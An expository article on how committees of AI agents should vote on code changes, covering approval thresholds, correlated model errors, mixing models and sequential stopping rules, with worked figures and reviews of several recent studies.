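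But a vote of 3 of 4 does better if the company can collect all four replies. At a cost ratio of 20, the company loses 217 units per 1,000 changes with this vote and 273 with the two pairs. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that splitting a committee into subcommittees might improve its decisions. It can do so when workers have different jobs, because a rejection from the only worker who checks security may deserve more weight than one from a worker who checks style. But if the members are equally able and err independently, splitting cannot improve on the best simple threshold, because the number of approvals then carries all the information in the votes. Splitting can still reduce the number of replies needed.

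*Design of Decision-Making Organizations* (Christensen and Knudsen, 2010) gives a general method for analysing structures between a pure hierarchy and a pure polyarchy. It proves how to arrange a given number of fallible people to make the organisation as reliable as possible, and illustrates the method with a bank. Their earlier paper, *Organizational Design and Resource Evaluation* (2006), argues that even a structure with very few evaluators can bring a significant improvement, and supports this with a simulation in which managers choose among innovations of unknown value. These results come from models and do not show that real organisations with such structures make fewer mistakes.

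This work builds on a theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon, who showed that engineers can build an almost perfectly reliable circuit from unreliable relays if they use enough of them. Sah (1991) objects that the theorem depends on an unlimited number of components, and therefore an unlimited budget, and has little to do with how the components are arranged. A plain committee also approaches perfection as it grows if the required share of approvals lies between p₂ and p₁. In the running example, any fixed share between 20 and 80 percent works. Unanimity lies outside that range, and a large team that requires it rejects nearly everything.

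### Evidence from mutual funds

Firms rarely keep records of the good projects they turned down, which makes the theory hard to test. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, found such records in mutual funds, which must regularly disclose the shares they hold. He compared what each fund bought with what it could have bought, and looked at how the shares performed the following quarter. The study covers 609 American funds and 153,457 decisions to buy between late 2004 and early 2007.

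Csaszar used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds into three groups. A single manager ran each of the 324 funds in the first group. In the 233 centralised funds, several managers had to agree on each purchase, and in the 52 decentralised funds, each manager could buy independently. As the theory predicts, centralised funds bought fewer different shares per quarter than decentralised funds, averaging 15.9 compared with 26.1.

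To measure errors, Csaszar compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios of the same size, drawn from shares that the fund had recently held. Decentralised funds missed fewer gains than centralised ones but suffered larger losses on what they bought. Both differences were about 0.16 standard deviations and statistically significant. Funds with one manager fell in between, but did not differ significantly from the centralised funds. The effects are small, and the regressions explain at most 2.4 percent of the variation in either error.

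The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on the number of purchases. The random portfolios are the same size as the fund's own, so buying more shares cannot explain the difference. Decentralised funds must have bought shares with both larger gains and larger losses than a random selection would contain. A preference for volatile shares would also produce this pattern. Csaszar controls for how closely each fund follows the market, but not for the volatility of the individual shares it chose.

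The study also provides little evidence about whether committees judge better than individuals. The two errors added up to about the same total in all three groups, no better than picking shares at random. Future share prices are very hard to predict, so a stricter rule could hardly separate good purchases from bad ones. A later study by Patel, Sarkissian and Xia did find that teams that shared decisions more equally tended to earn higher returns and choose shares more skilfully, according to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*. But a team of equals may still require everyone to agree, so equality does not imply a low threshold.

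Neither result helps a company choose between requiring 3 of 5 approvals and requiring 4 of 5, because Csaszar left out the funds that used an intermediate threshold, which were fewer than 1 percent of the total. He also assumed that co-managers decided unanimously whenever the description did not say how they worked together, so some funds may be in the wrong group.

### From firms to agents

Some of the model's simplifications fit agents better than people. Sah and Stiglitz left out incentives, although they considered them important in real firms. A fund manager may want a reputation of her own, and a middle manager may block a rival's project, but agents have no careers to protect. The model also assumes that all members are equally able, which is close to true for several copies of one language model.

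The table's figures assume independent errors, but copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. In the extreme case where five workers always give the same verdict, all five thresholds approve 80 percent of good changes and 20 percent of bad ones, and four of the replies add no information. When errors are partly shared, requiring unanimity rejects fewer good changes than the table predicts but approves more bad ones. Shared errors can therefore change the best threshold, as the title of *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* indicates.

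Workers might also vote differently if they know the threshold. Suppose a false acceptance is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, and the company requires all five workers to approve a change. A worker who finds a fault could reason that its vote matters only if the other four have approved. In that case the odds are still 576 to 1 that the change is good, so the worker should approve it anyway. Under the 4 of 5 rule, a worker's vote matters only if three of the others have approved and one has rejected. If the worker also finds a fault, the odds are 36 to 1, below the 100 to 1 needed for approval, so it should vote according to its own judgment. If the threshold is right, the company can tell every worker to judge the change without considering how the others might vote.

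A developer can also make each worker stricter or more lenient by changing its instructions. *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* shows that when an organisation chooses its size and threshold together, the best standard for each member depends only on the members' expertise. If that result carries over to AI agents, a developer could find good instructions once, then adjust only the number of workers and the threshold when costs change. A company with a fixed team size may still have to adjust the instructions when costs change.

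The most direct way to choose a threshold for agents is to run the whole team on past changes whose quality the company already knows. If the developer records all the votes, one run gives both error rates for every value of k, and the developer doesn't have to assume that errors are independent. Measuring the error rates of strict thresholds takes many bad changes, however. If errors were independent, a 4 of 5 team would approve fewer than one in 100 bad changes on average, so a test with 100 bad changes could easily show no false acceptances. The true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, more than four times the rate in the table.

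## Measuring how often agents make the same mistake

The voting tables so far assume that workers make errors independently. A company can test that assumption by counting how often two workers are wrong about the same change, among the past changes it uses to choose a threshold.

### Independent programmers, shared bugs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. This makes a system much more reliable only if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch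 an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

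*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It tried 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, of which 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, from 387 to 131. With independent failures, the average would have fallen below one.

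Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had earlier used the same specification and judged that ambiguity caused none of the shared faults they found. If ambiguity is the cause, adding workers who all read the same unclear instructions will not help much.

### Estimating shared error from past cases

Suppose the company in the running example takes 200 past changes that it knows were bad, and has two workers judge each one. Each worker wrongly approves 40 of them. If their errors were independent, both would approve the same bad change about 8 times (200 × 0.2 × 0.2). Suppose they do so 24 times. With e₁ and e₂ for the two error rates and b for the share of cases on which both are wrong, the correlation between their errors is

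$$r = \frac{b - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

In this example, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the workers' errors were independent and 1 if each worker were wrong exactly when the other was. At 0.5, a worker whose colleague is wrong has a 60 percent chance of being wrong too, compared with 20 percent if their errors were independent.

The company should repeat the calculation on good changes, because workers may share more mistakes on one kind than the other. For a larger team, it can average r over all pairs of workers. An estimate of 0.5 from 200 cases has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.65. If 10 percent of changes are bad, the company needs about 2,000 past changes to find 200 bad ones.

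A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts r into an effective number of votes. The share of workers who are wrong varies from case to case, and with n independent workers its variance is e(1 − e)/n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)r. The n workers therefore average out their errors only as well as a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

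Nine votes with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent votes. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here, however many workers the company adds.

Workers don't have to influence each other to share errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out that for repeated samples from one model, r measures how unevenly difficult the cases are. If the model is right with probability p_k on case k, and with probability p̄ on average, then

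$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

Suppose a model always judges three quarters of changes correctly but is right only 20 percent of the time on the rest. One sample is right 80 percent of the time overall, and r is 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. A vote among many samples settles on the answer the model gives most often, which is wrong for every hard change. The large vote is therefore right only 75 percent of the time, less often than a single sample. The effective number does not show this, because it measures how much the vote varies, not whether the vote is right.

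Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this account on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with 13 small open-weight models and up to 30 samples per question. When the models answered directly, voting barely improved accuracy, and the account predicted the voting accuracy to within half a percentage point on average.

### Correlations among 28 models

The largest measurement for approve-or-reject decisions comes from Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They used 28 models, 20 with downloadable weights and 8 commercial ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models judged 1,557 cases with known answers in four tasks:

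- deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim (400 cases)
- checking worked solutions to school mathematics problems, half of them with a planted arithmetic error (400)
- reviewing short programs, 157 of which contained a change that made them fail a test (357)
- telling true answers from common misconceptions (400)

Each model voted four times on every case, once at temperature 0 (the least random setting) and three times at 0.7. This produced 174,384 votes.

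Li and Hai report latent correlations, which are higher than the vote correlation r. In their model, each worker's hidden score for a case has a part that all workers share and a part of its own, and the worker errs when the score passes a cut-off. The latent correlation ρ is the fraction of the score's variance that comes from the shared part, while r is the correlation between the final verdicts. At 80 percent accuracy, a latent correlation of 0.58 corresponds to a vote correlation of about 0.35. The effective-number formula uses r, so nine votes count as 2.3 independent votes. A developer who used 0.58 by mistake would get 1.6.

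Repeated samples from one model were close to copies, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. A majority of three such samples made hardly any better decisions than one sample. Open-weight models from different families had average latent correlations of 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. The commercial models may share even more. On bad cases, their correlation was 0.90 in the evidence task and 0.78 in the misconception task, though these averages come from only 3 and 10 pairs of models. (Li and Hai could not estimate the correlation for models that approved or rejected nearly everything.)

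The models had to answer with a single word and could not reason first, so these figures may be too high for agents that work through a case. When Li and Hai let 11 of the open-weight models reason before voting, the models' estimated correlation on bad cases fell in all four tasks. But when they compared the same pairs of models with and without reasoning, the drop was statistically clear in only two tasks. In a smaller check with five models on the evidence task, reasoning also reduced the correlation between repeated samples from 1.00 to 0.80. The commercial models showed no clear change, but there were too few pairs to detect a moderate one.

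### The error that more votes cannot remove

If workers share part of their errors, the error rate of a majority vote does not fall to zero as the team grows. To see why, write a worker's score as

$$Z_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i$$

where W is the difficulty that all workers share on this case and ε_i is worker i's own deviation. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The worker errs when Z_i is above c, and c = Φ⁻¹(p) makes it right with probability p. (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

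Within one case, W is the same for everyone. The deviations ε_i are positive for half of a very large team and negative for the other half, so at least half the team errs once √ρ W reaches c. The majority is therefore wrong whenever W is greater than c/√ρ, which happens with probability

$$\varepsilon^{\infty} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For workers who are right 80 percent of the time, c is 0.842. With ρ = 0.58, the majority in an infinitely large vote is wrong when W is above 0.842/0.762 = 1.105, which happens in 13.5 percent of cases. This is about two thirds of a single worker's 20 percent error rate.

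| Workers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, latent correlation 0.58 | Effective number of votes at that correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.8% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.7% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 2.0% | 14.8% | 2.3 |
| no limit | 0% | 13.5% | 2.8 |

Three workers achieve about half the improvement possible with any number of workers. Adding the second and third reduces the error rate by 3.2 percentage points, while adding the next six reduces it by only another 2.0.

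The floor depends heavily on which models the company uses. Among pairs of open-weight models from different families, the 5th percentile of the latent correlation was about 0.24 and the 95th was 0.85. In the example, these correlations would put the floor at about 4 percent and 18 percent. A cleverer way of counting the workers' answers does not help if the workers are equally accurate and equally correlated. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same floor for the best possible rule when both answers are equally common.

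Real committees behave much as the formula suggests. When Li and Hai enlarged committees from 3 different models to 25, the average loss from wrong decisions fell by 21 percent in the evidence task, 13 percent in code review and 11 percent in the misconception task, which are small improvements for more than eight times as many votes. In mathematics, where many of the models judged hardly better than chance, the loss rose by 3 percent.

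### Choosing a threshold when errors are shared

Shared errors also change which threshold is best. The table compares five workers whose errors are independent with five whose errors have a latent correlation of 0.58 on both good and bad changes.

| Approvals needed | Bad changes approved, independent | Bad changes approved, shared | Good changes rejected, independent | Good changes rejected, shared |
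|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67.2% | 45.8% | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 26.8% | 0.7% | 8.4% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 15.7% | 5.8% | 15.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 3.3% | 67.2% | 45.8% |

The strict rules lose most of their protection when agents make the same mistakes. A unanimous vote then approves 3.3 percent of bad changes, about a hundred times as many as when errors are independent, although it also rejects fewer good ones.

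Suppose 10 percent of changes are bad and a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm as a false rejection. The best rule is to require 3 approvals from five independent workers, but 4 from five workers with shared errors. Three approvals against two rejections multiply the odds that a change is good by four when workers are independent, but by only 1.5 when they share errors. The smaller factor raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 14 to 1, short of the 20 to 1 the company needs to accept a change. Under the best rule for each, five independent workers reduce the loss per 1,000 changes from 580 units to 168, while five workers with shared errors reduce it only to 409.

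Li and Hai tested how much a better threshold saves in practice. They estimated error rates and correlations from the odd-numbered cases in each task, chose thresholds, and measured the loss on the even-numbered cases. Their loss adds the percentage of good cases rejected to a weighted percentage of bad cases accepted, and they averaged it over five weights between 0.25 and 4. (The weight combines how common bad cases are with how costly they are. A cost ratio of 20 in the running example gives a weight of 2.2.)

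| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Costs and error rates, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Costs, error rates and measured correlations | 50.77 |

Taking account of costs and each model's error rates produced 82 percent of the total saving of 9.48 units. Modelling the correlations saved only another 1.73 units (95 percent interval 0.68 to 2.33), although it changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases. A company that has not measured shared error can therefore get most of the benefit by setting a cost-based threshold first. Committees of different models gained about 20 percent over a simple majority, while committees of copies gained only 2 percent, because the threshold hardly matters when all the votes are the same.

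The correlations may matter more when the losses from the two kinds of error are more unequal than Li and Hai assumed. If a false acceptance causes 100 times the loss of a false rejection, the best rule under the independent model is to require approval from 4 of 5 workers in the running example. With the shared errors above, that rule loses 1,079 units per 1,000 changes, compared with 745 for unanimity. If workers share many more errors on bad changes than on good ones, unanimous approval can also be weaker evidence than approval by all but one, so agreement is not a reason to skip a later check.

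### When the vote loses to its best member

A majority vote among different models can be much more accurate than the average model but less accurate than the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

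Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together, but that is only part of the explanation. The vote also counted the weakest model's answers as much as the strongest's. The models scored from 57.7 to 90.5 percent, with a mean of 74.6, and the vote beat that mean by almost ten points and lost to only four of the fifteen models. A company that doesn't know which model is best would do well to take the vote, but one with labelled questions can find the best model and use it alone.

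Manrique and colleagues also report that on 98.4 percent of questions at least one model was right, and take this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of four-option questions. The reported figure is therefore little help in estimating how many of the lost answers a better rule could recover.

Shared error can be even more severe for numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions and measured errors in orders of magnitude. Estimates can be too high or too low, so averaging them should in principle cancel errors in opposite directions, whereas a vote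 can only outnumber wrong answers.

Averaging the agents' answers cancelled very little of their error. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, which makes a team of thirty equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent agents. The error of a team of thirty was lower than a single agent's by a median of 1.7 percent, and by 5.4 percent at most. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if each model's answers had been scattered around the true value, but they were scattered around a wrong value specific to each question. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this tendency accounted for only about a sixth of the shared error.

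Making the answers more random did not help either. In a test with four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the answers spread about four times as widely but changed the team's error by at most about 1 percent. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes turned off, so the figures may not hold for the strongest current agents.

### When to mix models

Using different models is the obvious remedy for copies that err together, but a weaker model can cost more than its independence is worth. Suppose a strong worker, right with probability s, votes with two weaker ones, each right with probability a, and all three err independently. If the weaker two disagree with each other, the strong worker decides. The vote therefore differs from the strong worker's own verdict only when both of the others oppose it, and it improves on that verdict only if

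$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^2 > \frac{s}{1-s}$$

If the strong worker is right 80 percent of the time, adding two partners raises accuracy only if each is right more than 67 percent of the time. Two partners at 70 percent would raise it to 82.6 percent, and two at 60 percent would lower it to 74.4 percent. If the strong worker is right 90 percent of the time, each partner must be right more than 75 percent of the time. Partners who tend to make the same mistakes need to be more accurate still.

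Turkmen and colleagues compared ways of picking a team from 12 models, using medical questions rewritten as true-or-false statements. Models from the same family had latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8, and models from different families about 0.4 to 0.5. Choosing the five most accurate models, several of them from OpenAI, gave an error rate of 17.0 percent. Choosing models with little overlap brought in some that were only about 66 percent accurate, and the error rate levelled off at around 17.3 percent. The best method added whichever model contributed the most new information about the right answer. It combined strong models from OpenAI, Qwen, Moonshot and Google, and had an error rate of 16.3 percent.

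The gain is small, since the best single model alone was wrong on about 17 percent of the questions. The method also needs a lot of labelled data, because it learns the most likely answer for every pattern of votes. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, many of them too rare to learn from, and the error rate rose again in larger teams.

The Fermi study had similar results. A mixed team of five similarly accurate models made errors 6.6 percent smaller than the average for teams of copies of each model. But none of 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Across the five-model mixtures, the team's error correlated almost perfectly with its members' average accuracy (0.98) and only weakly with how strongly their errors correlated (−0.10).

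Brand names don't reliably predict which models make the same mistakes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images and found vote correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after adjusting for the models' ability. Family may have mattered less in their study because the same-family pairs included models of very different sizes, such as Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. On the Colombian questions, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini's than like those of its sibling Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence of shared errors, because two accurate models will often agree when both are right.

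Giving each family one vote, so that a large family can't dominate, also has mixed results. In Bugaud's study, a version that gave stronger families more weight raised accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on one set of questions but lowered it by 0.60 points on another. The second set required reading text in images, and two of the models got less than half of it right. A gentler correction, which gave large families less weight and accurate ones more, improved accuracy on all three sets Bugaud tried, but by no more than 0.31 points.

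A company that already pays for several samples from one model therefore has a good reason to replace some of them with samples from other models of about the same accuracy. If one model is clearly more accurate than the others, the company should compare the mixed team with that model alone on past changes. It can calculate the loss for each possible team and threshold from the recorded verdicts of every candidate model, but it should test the best combination on changes it did not use to choose it.

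## Deciding when enough votes have been collected

A team that always collects five votes often collects some that make no difference. If the first three workers reject a change, the other two cannot get it approved under a majority rule. A stopping rule determines when the team has enough votes. An exact rule ends voting once the remaining votes cannot change the winner, so it always produces the same decision as the full vote. A statistical rule ends voting once one answer has a large enough lead, with a small risk that more votes would have reversed the decision.

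### Stopping when the winner is certain

In the running example, a majority vote among five workers is decided as soon as three agree. If the company asks them one at a time, it needs only three votes in 52 percent of cases and 3.63 on average. Accuracy stays at 94.2 percent with 27 percent fewer votes, although asking in sequence takes longer. Stricter thresholds also allow the company to stop early without changing the result. If a change needs 4 of 5 approvals, two rejections are enough to block it, so a bad change takes 2.49 votes on average and a good one 4.27.

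When a question has more than two possible answers, the leading answer can be certain to win without a majority. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, stop the vote when

$$m_1 > m_2 + (N - t)$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, N is the size of the team and t is the number of votes so far. For example, if seven of nine workers have voted and the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 1, the vote can stop. Two more votes for one of the runners-up would bring it only to 3.

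The EMS experiment used nine different models, among them GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, on five benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. The system calls five models at once, the smallest number that can settle a vote among nine, and then adds one at a time. It called an average of 5.84 models per question, used 44 percent fewer tokens than the full vote, and matched its average accuracy of 87.01 percent. The saving was smaller on harder questions. The first five votes settled 90 percent of grade-school mathematics problems but only a third of graduate-level science questions.

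EMS also starts with models that agreed with the team's decision on similar past questions. When Liu and colleagues called the models in random order instead, exact stopping alone used 31 percent fewer tokens, so the ordering accounts for less than half of the saving.

An exact rule reaches the same decision as the full vote, so it repeats every case in which a wrong majority outvotes a correct minority. It can also hide the disagreement, because if three workers wrongly approve a change and the vote stops, the company never learns that the other two would have rejected it. Polling models in order of past agreement makes this more likely, since a model that often dissents votes late even if its dissents are usually right.

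Liu and colleagues list eight early stops in the EMS results that do not fit the published rule. On one algebra question and seven science questions, stopping early gave a wrong answer where the full vote gave the right one. An exact rule cannot change the result if the models give the same answers in both votes. The list may come from another version of the rule or from a separate set of answers.

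*From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) proves that the exact rule can never save more than half the calls, because until half the votes are in, another answer could still win by taking all the rest. As the number of votes grows, the share of calls saved approaches m/(1 + m), where m is the difference in probability between the most common answer and the second most common. In the running example, m is 0.6, so the share approaches 37.5 percent.

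With a budget of 16 calls, exact stopping saved 28 percent of calls on multiple-choice questions and 30 percent on grade-school mathematics, without changing any final answer. On harder mathematics problems, where one small model's answers were more evenly split, the saving levelled off at 16 percent however large the budget. Statistical rules in the same study saved more calls but changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 answers.

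### Stopping when the lead is large enough

The standard statistical rule is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It updates the odds between two hypotheses after every observation and stops when the odds reach a limit chosen in advance. If the observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

In the running example, the hypotheses are that a change is good and that it is bad. An approval and a rejection cancel out, as they do in a fixed vote, so only the lead counts. Wald's test then amounts to asking workers until one answer leads by k votes.

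The chance of a right decision is the same as in a fixed vote that ends with a lead of k. Turning every vote in a sequence into its opposite changes a right decision into a wrong one that is (q/p)^k times as probable, where p is a worker's accuracy and q = 1 − p, so

$$P_k = \frac{1}{1 + (q/p)^k}$$

The expected number of votes follows from how fast the lead grows. Each vote moves the right answer's lead by p − q on average, which is 0.6 votes here. When voting stops, the lead is either k or −k, and its average is k(2P_k − 1). Dividing the average final lead by the average change per vote gives

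$$E[N] = \frac{k\,(2P_k - 1)}{p - q}$$

| Rule | Accuracy | Average number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes | 94.2% | 5 |
| Five votes, exact stopping | 94.2% | 3.6 |
| Lead of 2 | 94.1% | 2.9 |
| Nine votes | 98.0% | 9 |
| Nine votes, exact stopping | 98.0% | 6.2 |
| Lead of 3 | 98.5% | 4.8 |

Stopping at a lead of 2 votes is almost as accurate as always collecting five votes, and it needs about three fifths as many. It uses few votes on changes that workers agree about and more on those they dispute. For the same reason, stopping at a lead of 3 is much more accurate than five fixed votes and needs slightly fewer on average. If 10 percent of changes are bad and a false acceptance does 20 times as much harm as a false rejection, the loss per 1,000 changes is 168 units with five fixed votes and 45 with a lead of 3.

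The company can also require different leads for approval and rejection. If it approves at a lead of 3 but rejects at a lead of 2, it accepts 1.5 percent of bad changes and rejects 6.2 percent of good ones, using 4.4 votes on average. Compared with requiring a lead of 3 for both, this uses about half a vote less per change but rejects more good changes.

Some votes run much longer than the average. With a required lead of 2, 68 percent of votes end after two replies, but about 3 percent need more than six. A company will usually want to limit the number of replies, then take whichever answer is ahead or ask a person to decide.

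All these figures assume that every vote brings new evidence, and a large lead is misleading when workers share the same errors. If a change is so deceptive that each worker has only a 20 percent chance of judging it correctly, a team that waits for a lead of 3 votes reaches the wrong verdict 98.5 percent of the time.

### When the workers' accuracy is unknown

A developer has to know how accurate the workers are to convert a lead in votes into the probability that the leading answer is correct. Small differences in accuracy matter when it is close to one half. Workers who are right 55 percent of the time need a lead of 21 to reach 98.5 percent accuracy, which takes about 204 votes on average, compared with 4.8 for workers who are right 80 percent of the time.

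If a developer who doesn't know the accuracy runs an ordinary significance test after every vote and stops at the first significant result, the error rate will be higher than the test's nominal rate, because each extra test is another opportunity for a misleading lead to appear by chance. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that keeps the probability of wrongly certifying an answer as the model's most common one below a chosen level, no matter when the developer stops. The method doesn't protect against the model's most common answer being wrong.

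The same limitation applies to *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a rule that estimates the gap between the two most common answers as samples come in. If the gap is too small for the remaining budget to settle the question, the rule gives no answer, and the developer can then allow more samples, switch models or call in a person.

With a small open-weight model on grade-school mathematics, BARS used 22.3 percent fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight, but left 18.8 percent of the questions unanswered. A person or another system has to answer those, so the real saving is smaller. These results also come from a version of the rule without a guarantee, because the version with one could not reach a decision with so few samples.

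### Calling a second model when the first is inconsistent

More votes from one model are of little use if they repeat the same mistakes. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes ModelSwitch, a method that brings in another model when the first one's answers disagree. With two models, it takes half the allotted samples from the first. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer and stops. Otherwise it takes the other half from the second model and holds a weighted vote over all the answers.

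ModelSwitch, run with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash and a budget of 16 samples, used about a third fewer samples on average over six benchmarks. On MathBench, a collection of mathematics questions, it answered 79.7 percent correctly, compared with 75.3 percent for a vote among 16 samples from Gemini alone and 72.7 percent for the same vote with GPT-4o mini alone.

In a plain vote between two models, stopping when the first model's eight answers agree never changes the result as long as ties go to the first model, because the second model's eight answers can at most produce a tie. The higher accuracy must therefore come from mixing the models, and early stopping only reduces the number of answers needed. With three or more models, stopping early can change the result, because two later models that agree could outvote the first.

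ModelSwitch relies on consistent answers usually being right. Chen and colleagues found a moderate to strong relationship between consistency and accuracy in all six models they tested, on two sets of mathematics problems. The relationship may be much weaker on other tasks. Li and Hai's models, which had to give a one-word verdict, repeated their answers almost every time, whether right or wrong, so ModelSwitch would hardly ever have called a second model.

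### Why long tasks need a larger lead

In a long task, one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. If a task has s steps, each independently right with probability P, the chance of completing it without an error is P^s. When P is 99 percent, that chance falls below one half after 69 steps.

Suppose the company bundles 20 changes into a release and wants all 20 verdicts to be right. Single workers get all 20 right in 1 percent of releases. Requiring a lead of 2 votes raises the figure to 30 percent, a lead of 3 to 73 percent and a lead of 4 to 93 percent. Going from a lead of 3 to a lead of 4 takes about 35 more votes per release.

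The required lead grows only slowly with the length of the task. After voting, each step is wrong with a probability of about (q/p)^k, so a task of s steps contains about s(q/p)^k errors on average. To complete the task without an error with probability t, the team needs approximately

$$k \ge \frac{\ln\bigl(s / (-\ln t)\bigr)}{\ln(p/q)}$$

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, because each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by p/q, while each extra step adds only one more chance to fail. With workers who are right 80 percent of the time, raising the lead by one allows a task four times as long. A million steps with a 95 percent chance of success would require a lead of 13 and about 22 votes per step. For the same task, workers who are right 99.9 percent of the time would need a lead of only 3.

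### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation in a system called MAKER. Its task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more. MAKER had to solve it with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

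Most of the earlier failures were probably slips in carrying out the moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that when models had an explicit method for a ten-disk puzzle, their accuracy fell with length as it would if small random errors were accumulating.

MAKER assigns each move to a new agent. The agent receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system collects replies until one leads by k votes, then passes the position in that reply to the next agent. Two replies count as the same vote only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.

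Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a random sample of steps and calculated what each would cost for a 95 percent chance of a perfect run. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, was the cheapest of the commercial models, although o3-mini made fewer errors per step. Because voting corrected mistakes, a low price per reply mattered more than a small gain in accuracy.

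The required lead was 3 votes. Without voting, a worker with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the researchers found for short replies, would make about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of 2 would reduce that to one error on average, but only 35 percent of runs would be perfect. A lead of 3 would raise that share to 99.9 percent.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most steps needed only the minimum three votes, and after the third round the number of undecided steps fell exponentially. The simpler rule of accepting the first answer to receive three votes would also have solved the puzzle. One perfect run is consistent with the calculation, but it isn't enough to tell whether the true chance of success was 95 percent or, say, 60 percent.

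### Discarding suspicious replies

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. About one in ten replies longer than 700 tokens was wrong. In one of them, the agent made an early mistake and then repeated the same arguments until it ran out of space.

Overlong or badly formatted replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the system allowed long replies and repaired faulty formatting, and it fell when the system discarded such replies. An earlier check had found no step that was wrong in both of two runs over 10,000 steps, but each run probably contained only ten or twenty errors, too few to reveal a modest overlap.

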